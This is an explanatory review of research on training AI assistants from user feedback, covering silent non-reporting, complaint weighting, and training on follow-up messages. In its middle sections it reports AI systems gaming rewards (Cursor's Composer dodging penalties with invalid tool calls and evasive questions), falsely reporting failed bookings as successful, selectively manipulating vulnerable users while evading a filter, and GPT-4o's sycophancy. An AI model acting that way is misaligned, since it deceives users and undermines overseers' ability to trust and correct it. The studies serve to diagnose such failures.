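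Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them. Almost nobody in the early 1990s had used a computer that behaved socially, whereas everybody has now. This explanation is plausible, but the replication doesn't test it, because the two groups of students also differed in country and generation. The original result may also have been a fluke of a small sample. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite to both machines because they assumed the two were connected through the cloud.

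Other attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. Leichtmann and Nitsch failed to find a similar effect with robots in 2020. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which repeated a 2019 study of chatbots, found that a conversational tone still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study.

These experiments don't show whether people are polite to ChatGPT. The desktop computer they used had no voice, never called itself "I" and never expressed an emotion, while ChatGPT writes in the first person and apologises. People who are blunt with a plain desktop tutor might still be gentle with a chatbot that thanks them for their patience. The experiments also asked everyone for a rating, and someone who softens a rating when asked for one might still give a correction that they need for their work.

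Even if people are polite to chatbots, politeness is a poor explanation for why they correct chatbots less than they correct people. It should hold users back at least as much with a human partner, whose feelings they could hurt. In Amiot and colleagues' experiment, participants paired with a chatbot saved their criticisms for the researchers, much as Nass and colleagues' students did. But politeness can't easily explain why they also argued less than participants whose partner was supposedly a researcher.

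Politeness remains a possible reason why some users say nothing to an AI, and this matters for design. Making an assistant more humanlike should draw out more objections from users who keep quiet because they see it as a mere tool, but it should make users who keep quiet out of politeness even quieter. If there are users of both kinds, an average might show no effect.

### Does changing the assistant's role change what people do?

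To blame the tool view for users' silence, researchers would have to show that people see an AI as a tool when they would see a human helper as a partner, that this view makes them expect less from objecting, and that this lower expectation makes them object less. Several studies support parts of this explanation.

Wiesenfeld and Nov's *Autonomy or Guidance* provides evidence that people want different things from AI and human advisers. The study asked members of the public about four styles of advice on health and finance. People preferred information with a recommendation from a human expert, but information alone from an AI. In both cases, they rejected styles that restricted their choice.

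A preference for options over recommendations fits the idea of AI as an instrument that the user controls. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) describes a similar view among people preparing to negotiate at work, who treated AI systems as "controlled tools for generating choices". They wanted to decide what to read and when. One, who favoured a written handbook over an AI coach, likened the handbook to a printed map rather than Google Maps.

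These findings support only the beginning of the chain, because neither study counted objections. People who want control might object more, because they have a clear idea of what they asked for, or less, because someone who receives five options can ignore four without telling the assistant they were bad.

What people say they want from AI also differs from what they use. A commentary, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov's own observation that many people go on using AI agents that make decisions for them. It also quotes their summary of earlier research in which people were more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the gap nearly vanished when the AI seemed more human. If so, the role people give an AI is fairly easy to change. But if people follow a humanlike AI's advice more readily, they may also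 correct it less.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first judged AI advisers and then considered the same advisers for tasks that gave the AI more autonomy. The more autonomy a role involved, the more often they chose to use none of the advisers. This is another kind of silent exit, made before the work begins, so people who agree to use an agent are not a random sample of those who were offered one.

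Khadpe and colleagues went further and varied the AI's role themselves. They asked 140 people to plan a trip with what seemed to be a chatbot. Some participants read that it was modelled on a "toddler", others on an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", and a comparison group read no description. Customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing which description, if any, each participant had read.

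Afterwards, participants rated how likely they would be to cooperate with the chatbot and to help it. On a five-point scale, the two less competent characters averaged 4.39 and the two more competent ones averaged 3.69. Warmer characters also averaged higher than colder ones, at 4.23 compared with 3.85. People also wrote more to the warmer characters, about 101 words per conversation compared with 82.

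This shows that a short description can change how willing people feel to help an AI, even when its behavior stays the same. Khadpe and colleagues think that people judged the chatbot against their expectations, so competent performance impressed them from a "toddler" but not from an "executive". The result reversed among 80 other people who were given the same descriptions but never used the chatbot. They were more willing to cooperate with the characters that sounded competent (2.80 compared with 1.58). So a description that discourages cooperation at first may encourage it after a good experience.

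The experiment provides much less evidence about corrections. A program that sorts words into categories, such as words for emotions, found no significant differences between the groups' conversations, but it wasn't designed to detect objections. The workers also did the task well, so participants had few mistakes to point out. Every description likened the chatbot to a kind of person, so the experiment didn't test the tool view.

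Xiao and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence on feedback because their study, unlike the others, connects it to the assistant's role. They studied a voice assistant for a music-streaming service and found that people were more willing to answer its requests for feedback when it was introduced as a learner or a collaborator. *Feedback by Design* cites this work as a sign that design affects people's willingness to offer corrections.

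This evidence still doesn't show that users will object unprompted. Objecting unprompted takes more initiative than answering a request, and Corti's participants did it far less readily. Users who are willing to answer may also have no criticism to give.

The word "learner" may also have worked by giving people information, since it implies that the assistant will use their feedback. Believing that would raise f in the decision rule, but a user could believe it and still think of the assistant as a tool, just as someone can train a spam filter by marking messages as junk without regarding it as a partner.

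## What does a model learn when silence is read as approval?

The model learns to avoid complaints, which is not always the same as avoiding mistakes. If some failures draw fewer complaints than others, training can make an assistant worse while its complaint rate falls. Simulations and simple arithmetic show this clearly, but real products provide less evidence. The best-documented case, a flattering version of ChatGPT released in April 2025, shows what can happen when users approve of bad answers rather than stay silent about them.

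### Failure rates and complaint rates

Suppose a certain kind of answer fails at rate q, and a user who gets a failed answer complains with probability c. If nobody complains about good answers, the share of conversations with a complaint is q × c. A trainer who counts every silent conversation as a success will conclude that 1 − qc of the answers are good, when the true share is 1 − q. The estimate is too high by

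(1 − qc) − (1 − q) = q(1 − c)

which is the share of conversations that failed in silence. If 20% of answers fail and users complain about half of the failures, the trainer sees complaints in 10% of conversations and thinks that 90% of answers are good. In fact 80% are.

Reading silence as approval need not harm training, which depends more on comparisons between answers than on absolute scores. If users complain about the same fraction c of failures for every kind of answer, complaint rates are failure rates multiplied by c, so the ranking stays correct.

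The trainer needs more data because dividing the observed complaint rate by c to estimate q also magnifies the random error. Matching the precision of a log that captured every failure takes (1 − qc) / (c(1 − q)) times as many conversations, or about 1/c times as many when failures are rare. If users report one failure in ten, the trainer needs roughly ten times the data, which a company with millions of users can easily collect.

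More data won't help if c differs between kinds of answer. In this invented example, an assistant can write plain or polished answers, and users are less likely to complain when a polished answer fails than when a plain one does.

| | Plain answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (q) | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that a failure draws a complaint (c) | 50% | 12% |
| Observed complaint rate (qc) | 10% | 3.6% |
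| Estimated share of good answers | 90% | 96.4% |
| True share of good answers | 80% | 70% |

Training on these estimates would favour the polished answers, which are worse. Polished answers would still look better with a smaller gap in complaints, as long as users complained about fewer than a third of the failures in those answers.

Suppose the assistant begins with an even mix of the two styles, so that 25% of its answers fail and 6.8% draw complaints. Training then moves it entirely to polished answers. Failures rise to 30% while complaints fall to 3.6%, so anyone judging by the complaint rate would think mistakes had nearly halved.

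A model can lower its complaint rate by failing less often or by failing in ways that people don't report, and both earn the same reward. The second may be easier to learn, since a model can sound confident even when its answer is wrong.

### What companies have done with silence

Developers can instead treat silence as a lack of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this when it trained a reward model on heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, so an answer that solved someone's problem but didn't get a heart had the same label as a wrong answer.

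The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. But people mostly gave hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the reward model penalised some appropriate refusals. When the researchers gave it a fairly large weight in training, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier, and it produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the researchers pushed the training too far.

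A third option is to discard the silent conversations and average the remaining ratings. This usually makes an assistant look worse than it is, because unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system that scored 34% on its users' ratings and 83% after correction. The 83% is an estimate, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

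Discarding data can also create an incentive to fail in ways that get discarded. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Cursor retrains its model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. It originally discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to open a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

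In a second case, Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made and didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and kept doing so until Cursor noticed it was editing less and changed the reward.

Both gaps came from Cursor's own rules, not from users keeping quiet. But they show that training a real product can make a failure more common when it isn't penalized, and failures that users don't report aren't penalized either.

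Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about catching such problems, because real users are less forgiving than a simulated test and each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". This is true of failures users can see. Cursor also reports that an update reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.1%, but that alone could mean either that the code improved or that its bugs became harder to notice. The share of edits surviving in users' code also rose by 2.3%, which is more reassuring, although edits with unnoticed bugs can survive too.

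### Why the logs can't supply the missing number

A complaint rate of 3.6% could mean that an assistant fails 30% of the time and users report 12% of its failures. It could equally mean that the assistant fails 3.6% of the time and users report every failure, or that it fails 90% of the time and they report 4%. More logs of the same kind would make the 3.6% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these is true.

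Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a judgement is recorded depends on the judgement itself. Counting positive ratings as well doesn't solve the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan point out that the log then gives two rates, thumbs up and thumbs down, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers, the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks.

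For example, suppose 5% of conversations get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down. The assistant could be satisfying 70% of users, with 7% of satisfied users and 33% of dissatisfied users clicking. Or it could be satisfying only 30% of users, with 17% of satisfied users and 14% of dissatisfied users clicking.

### Weighting the complaints that arrive

A trainer who knew c could correct for this by counting each complaint as 1/c failures, which is two for a plain answer and about eight for a polished one. The estimated failure rates would then be 10% / 0.5 = 20% for plain answers and 3.6% / 0.12 = 30% for polished ones, which restores the correct ranking. This is a form of inverse propensity weighting, a standard way to correct surveys in which some groups answer less often than others.

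A wrong value of c leads to a wrong estimate. If the trainer assumes that users report 24% of failures in polished answers, twice the true share, the estimated failure rate is 15%, and polished answers still look better than plain ones.

Weighting also becomes useless when c is close to zero. Suppose users report only one failure in a thousand, and 300 of 1,000 answers fail. About three times out of four, there will be no complaints, and the trainer will estimate a failure rate of zero. A single complaint would count as 1,000 failures and raise the estimate to 100%. The estimates would be correct on average over many repetitions, but each one would be far from the true 30%. If users never notice a certain kind of error, there are no complaints to weight.

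Researchers have tested corrections of this kind on answers of known quality by simulating users who react to only some of them. Morandi and Viswanathan used a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and simulated dissatisfied users who were up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones. They based their weights on how often users reacted to each topic.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
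|---|---|
| True value | 62% |
| Average of the ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by each topic's reaction rate | 38% |
| Statistical model with vague assumptions about who reacts | 30% |
| The same model with specific assumptions | 55% |

Weighting by topic left an error of about 25 percentage points because, within each topic, dissatisfied users were still more likely to react. The last model came closest, although its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. It assumed that roughly 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to react.

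Those assumptions were close to the values built into the simulation, where satisfied users reacted at an average rate of about 7%. A trainer who roughly knows users' habits can therefore correct for them, but a trainer with only a log might not know those habits. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to react, the same assumptions made the model less accurate than the plain average of the ratings. The model was off by 12.5 points, and the average by 2.5.

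In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the reverse of missing complaints, where the log records only signs of approval, such as copying an answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and have a reason to copy it, so the copy rate, like the complaint rate, is the product of two probabilities. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in a casual chat. If the trainer counts uncopied answers as disliked, casual chat replies will look worse than they are.

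The researchers trained a reward model alongside a second model that estimates how likely a user is to act on each answer. They hid most of the known preferences in three datasets and measured how well each method recovered them. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the method did no better than guessing the average.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers counted as disliked | Standard weighting | Two models trained together |
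|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

A small chat model trained with the new reward model also behaved better, scoring 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, compared with 0.84 for one trained with the naive reward model.

The log alone can't show whether people dislike an answer or just have no use for a copy, because the number of copies depends only on the probability that a user likes the answer multiplied by the probability that they would copy it if they did. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked each answer and who would have acted are already correct. Those estimates were good enough in their simulations, but this hasn't been tested with real users.

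### Checking a sample of silent conversations

The trainer can find the missing number by having someone check a random sample of conversations in which nobody complained. Suppose the log contains 10,000 conversations with polished answers. Users complained in 360 and were silent in 9,640. Reviewers check 400 of the silent ones, chosen at random, and find that the assistant failed in 110, or 27.5%. The estimated failure rate is then

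q = 0.036 + 0.964 × 0.275 ≈ 30%

and the complaint probability is c = 0.036 / 0.30 = 12%.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 plain answers receive complaints, and reviewers find 44 failures among 400 of the silent conversations. The estimated failure rate for plain answers is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 ≈ 20%. With these sample sizes, the margins of error are about four percentage points for polished answers and three for plain ones, so 800 checks are enough to show that ranking the two styles by complaint rate puts them in the wrong order.

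The trainer can then use the measured values of c to weight the complaints, or train the reward model partly on the reviewers' judgements. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend checking any corrected estimate against a small set of conversations that people have judged, because the gap shows how much bias is left.

Reviewers should check some of the complaints too, because users sometimes object to correct answers. The method also depends on reviewers spotting failures that users miss. If polished answers mislead reviewers as much as users, the sample will produce the same mistaken ranking. Even a good reviewer can't tell from a transcript whether a recommended restaurant had closed or the user had wanted something else, so some audits would need to check facts or ask the user.

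A random sample is also poor at finding rare failures. If an assistant behaves badly with 2% of its users, and those users chat as often as everyone else, a sample of 400 conversations would include only about eight of theirs.

### Training a model to win approval

A 2% minority caused trouble in a set of experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

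In one setting, simulated users asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the assistant told them about the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the trip was a good idea. The probability that a user complains about a hidden failure like this is near zero until the user discovers it. The simulated users, however, rated the false reports positively rather than staying silent.

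In another setting, users discussed personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. Using reviewers' judgements as a reward could have the same effect, since training would favour failures that reviewers miss.

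The experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would earn good ratings. The results show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how often real people give them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives some reason for concern about approval in real chats. Liu and colleagues found that prompts behind positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In one example, the user reacted positively after getting the model to break its safety rules.

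### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after those experiments appeared, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

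OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem, but it called this an early assessment and thought that changes involving memory and newer data might also have contributed.

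*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a similar explanation based on interviews with current and former OpenAI staff. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it because of these results. The teams that investigated afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

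OpenAI replaced HH with the March version, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, so the reward added in April is probably not the whole explanation.

The episode is good evidence that rewarding users' approval can contribute to flattery in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but much weaker evidence about silence. OpenAI's accounts describe what users clicked and preferred, not how training treated conversations without a rating. The problem might have been just as bad if every user had rated every answer, because many people like being flattered. Weighting the ratings to make up for quiet users would not have corrected for that preference.

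Once the update was public, OpenAI's most vocal users immediately complained about the absurd praise, which helped get the update reversed within days. The small tests before release had produced no such warning. Public complaints can reveal failures that individual ratings miss, because people who see a ridiculous answer posted online can object to it even if the person who received it was pleased.

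Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good, and would give more weight to expert testers. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, which it had not been doing.

OpenAI also changed its training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal. In early tests with real users, GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI measured this on a random sample of the assistant's answers, including those that nobody had rated. Such a sample can reveal flattery whether users enjoyed or ignored it, as long as whoever scores the answers recognises it.

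*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on people's preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with them. It concerns the preferences people express, so it also doesn't establish how much harm comes from the objections they never make.

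## How much can a model learn from the reactions users do leave?

Training a small model on users' complaints usually makes it somewhat better at following instructions. But where researchers also tried training without the complaints, they often got most of the same gain. They disagree about how much the complaints themselves add and whether the usual ways of scoring answers can detect it.

### From a complaint to a training example

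The manager who got a note announcing a Saturday meeting typed "No, Thursday". To learn from her message, a developer first has to find it among millions of others. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched for this kind of feedback by giving a language model whole conversations and descriptions of their five feedback labels, and asking it to copy out any user text that fitted one. Ideally, it would copy out "No, Thursday" and label it "make aware with correction".

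The model needed the labels. When the researchers left them out and asked for any text showing how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched a passage that a human reader had marked. With the labels, it found more than half of the reader's passages but also flagged 76 others. Some of those were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a complaint about missing information, while the researchers considered it a new question.

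Once the developer has found the complaint, there are three main ways to train on it.

The simplest approach is to penalise the old answer, making the Saturday note less likely. This works even if the manager only says "wrong", but the model doesn't learn what to write instead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used KTO, a method that trains a model on answers marked good or bad and doesn't need two answers to the same request.

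The developer can also have a model rewrite the note in light of "No, Thursday" and train the assistant to prefer the new version. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to maximise

log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, y⁺ the Thursday note and y⁻ the Saturday note. π is the probability that the model gives a note, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the model learns. The total rises as the Thursday note becomes more likely than it was before training and the Saturday note becomes less likely.

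The third way needs no rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the original request together with the user's later complaint, and measure how likely it now finds each token (a word or part of a word) of its old answer. The training signal for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) )

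where o is the user's follow-up. Suppose the model originally gave "Saturday" a probability of 70%, and gives it 2% after seeing "No, Thursday". Then A = log(0.02 / 0.70) ≈ −3.6, and training makes "Saturday" much less likely in that position. The greeting "Hi team" is about as likely as before, so its signal is near zero and training leaves it alone. Over many examples, the model moves towards the answers it would have given if it had known what the user was going to say.

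This shows which words a complaint affects. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the strongest penalties fell on words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just".

### What the complaints added

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their search on the LMSYS chats and extracted 173,859 examples of feedback, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one. They first trained three models to imitate about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

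But the original models had never been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat transcripts would have helped. The researchers checked this by training the largest model on the same number of random chats. That version beat the original in 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. Penalising answers that users had called wrong raised the figure to 79%.

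Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user seemed to want, then rewrite the answer with that summary in its instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers trained small models to imitate the better answers and then used DPO on the pairs. The score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

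For comparison, they trained Phi 3 on a similar number of pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that involves no user complaints. GPT-4 wrote two answers to each prompt and picked the better one. Phi 3 then scored 32.5%, so most of its improvement didn't depend on users' complaints. With another small model, Qwen 2, the UltraFeedback pairs worked slightly better (40.6%) than those based on complaints (39.4%). The complaint-based pairs worked better when Qwen 2 wrote the answers itself.

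Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite its own answers in response to complaints from WildChat. They also added a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences based on past conversations, to the request x in the DPO formula. A stronger model then imitated the user who had made the request and compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. After training, Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. It reached 46.3% when the researchers instead trained Llama on answers it had regenerated without seeing the complaints.

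On AlpacaEval 2, the two versions scored 35.2% and 34.7%. The complaints therefore seem to have helped the model satisfy the kind of user who made them but added almost nothing on general questions. In a blind test, ten participants preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with new ones from Llama. The users' complaints, however, were about the original answers. Llama generated the replacements with the surrounding conversation as context, and many probably had similar faults, but a complaint about a missing detail would make no sense if Llama's answer included that detail.

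Jin and colleagues also used simulated users to test complaints about mathematics. For 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps, the simulated user said something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After training on solutions rewritten in response to these complaints, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This suggests that a complaint can be useful without containing the right answer. But each simulated complaint pointed to an error that a person had marked, whereas real users sometimes object to correct answers. The researchers also didn't report how much Llama would have improved after training on solutions rewritten without any complaint.

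Kleine Buening and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that follow-up messages help, because they didn't use another model to write better answers for theirs to copy. They trained models on 14,000 of the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model also improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, technical problems, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (37.9% to 46.1%) but got a little worse at technical problems. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9%, so copying those answers can't explain the gain.

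The table compares training with and without users' reactions. The scores come from different tests, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| Study and model | Measure | Without users' reactions | With users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Wins against original model | 75% (random chats) | 78% (praised answers) |
| Shi and colleagues, Phi 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.5% (GPT-4's choices) | 34.9% |
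| Shi and colleagues, Qwen 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.6% (GPT-4's choices) | 39.4% |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.7% (regenerated answers) | 35.2% |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated verdict of the user | 46.3% (regenerated answers) | 52.0% |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3% (no further training) | 51.9% |

These are all small models, and most of the complaints are about answers from 2023 and 2024. A company that trained its current model on recent complaints about that model's answers might gain more, because the complaints would be about mistakes the model still makes. It might gain less if users rarely notice the remaining mistakes.

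### Why complaints might make a model worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate those answers. The first of three versions used a random sample of requests. The other two used requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, but GPT-4o-mini saw the complaints in only one of them.

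The researchers scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which contains longer, more complex requests from real users. These are the results with requests from WildChat.

| What the model learned to imitate | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
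| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints produced the best models on the short questions but the worst of the trained models on the harder ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before training. When the requests came from LMSYS, the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and they helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

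Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess what the user hasn't said. That could help with a short, vague question but hurt with a long request that already specifies what the user wants. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan, the rewritten answer to the first message will be a vegan recipe. A model that imitates that answer could learn to give vegan recipes to people who asked for pasta.

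Praise causes a different problem because some of it rewards a model for breaking its safety rules. In the LMSYS chats, users often gave such praise to encourage the model to continue, and training on it would make these jailbreaks more likely. The problem seems to depend on who is using the assistant. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality on average than the others, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to difficult questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their 8,400 praised answers from LMSYS, so their training data may include some successful jailbreaks.

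A model can also learn harmful preferences from complaints, such as a user's objection that an answer is too tame. Shi and colleagues added "The response should be safe" to GPT-4's instructions, but acknowledge that this isn't foolproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Is the scoring at fault?

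In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that complaints are useful and that the usual ways of scoring answers fail to show this. They gave a model faulty answers from real conversations and asked it to write better ones, either with or without the user's complaint. A second model read the complaint and judged whether each revision had dealt with it. They also planted errors in 500 good answers, for instance by swapping the name of one software library for another, and wrote simulated complaints about those errors.

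| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% |

With planted errors, even a bare "wrong" raised the large model's success rate by about 3 percentage points and the small model's by 10. Saying what was wrong raised the rates by about 6 and 17 points, and saying how to fix it raised them by 9 and 32.

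The judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For the large model's revisions of real answers, the judge preferred the one written without the complaint 55% of the time and the one written with it 33% of the time. In the 215 cases where, according to the earlier judgements, only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge still chose the other revision 63% of the time.

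Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation is that a model asked to improve an answer without a complaint tends to polish the style, which judges favour. Judges also did worse at recognising corrections to errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. If this is right, automatic judges are most likely to miss the effects of the most valuable complaints.

However, some of the gap between 70% and 89% comes from the design of the test. The judge used the user's complaint to decide whether a revision succeeded, and only one of the two revisers had seen that complaint. If the user complained that a recipe wasn't vegan, the other reviser had no way to know. The result shows that models can act on complaints, but not that complaints lead to better answers for everyone who makes the same request.

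The researchers tried to deal with this by having a model remove complaints that reflected one person's taste, which left 47.9% of all the complaints. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them. This filter may explain much of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who trained on complaints without removing the personal ones. Training on complaints about real errors could improve a model even if training on complaints in general makes it worse.

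The judgements about real conversations are also shaky. When people checked a sample of them, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. A kappa of 0.24 would mean about 62% raw agreement if half of the revisions had fixed the problem, and about 86% if nine in ten had. But the check covered only 63 revisions, and many real complaints, such as "that's wrong", don't contain enough information to tell whether a revision succeeded.

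Errors in these judgements matter most for the 215 cases. If both revisions fixed the problem, mistakenly marking one as a failure is enough to put the case in that group. The later preference for the "unfixed" answer could then be reasonable.

The planted errors provide firmer evidence, and the result is milder. In 205 cases, only the large model's informed revision had fixed the error. The judge chose that revision in 55% of them and the unfixed answer in 39%. It makes too many mistakes to be a good guide to whether complaints help, but it doesn't consistently prefer the wrong answer.

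Poor judging doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, either. In one of their LMSYS comparisons, a reward model was given the user's complaint along with the answers, and it still scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time. GPT-4 also scored both of their benchmarks. If it simply couldn't detect the benefits of complaints, it's hard to see why complaints raised most of the MT-Bench scores but lowered every WildBench score.

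Other work supports the narrower point that judges need to know what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often preferred answers that ignored a user's wishes until they gave it a checklist of those wishes. With the checklist, its choices matched people's 57% of the time. People agreed with each other 63% of the time, so even well-informed judges often differ.

If automatic judges overlook real corrections, that also affects training. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, and filtered the rest for quality. Without this filtering, the gain on their test with real users' requests was 2.5 points instead of 23.4, so most complaints were evidently too noisy to use directly. But the filter may also have removed good corrections that the reward model wrongly scored low. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect complaints to be just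 as useful for training as for revising a single answer, but they didn't train any models to test this.

### Reading the mouse instead of the message

A model can learn from complaints only about failures that users mention. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of people's opinions in how they read. They paid online workers to ask chatbots about topics such as people or places the workers had heard of but didn't know well. A website recorded the position of each worker's mouse about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

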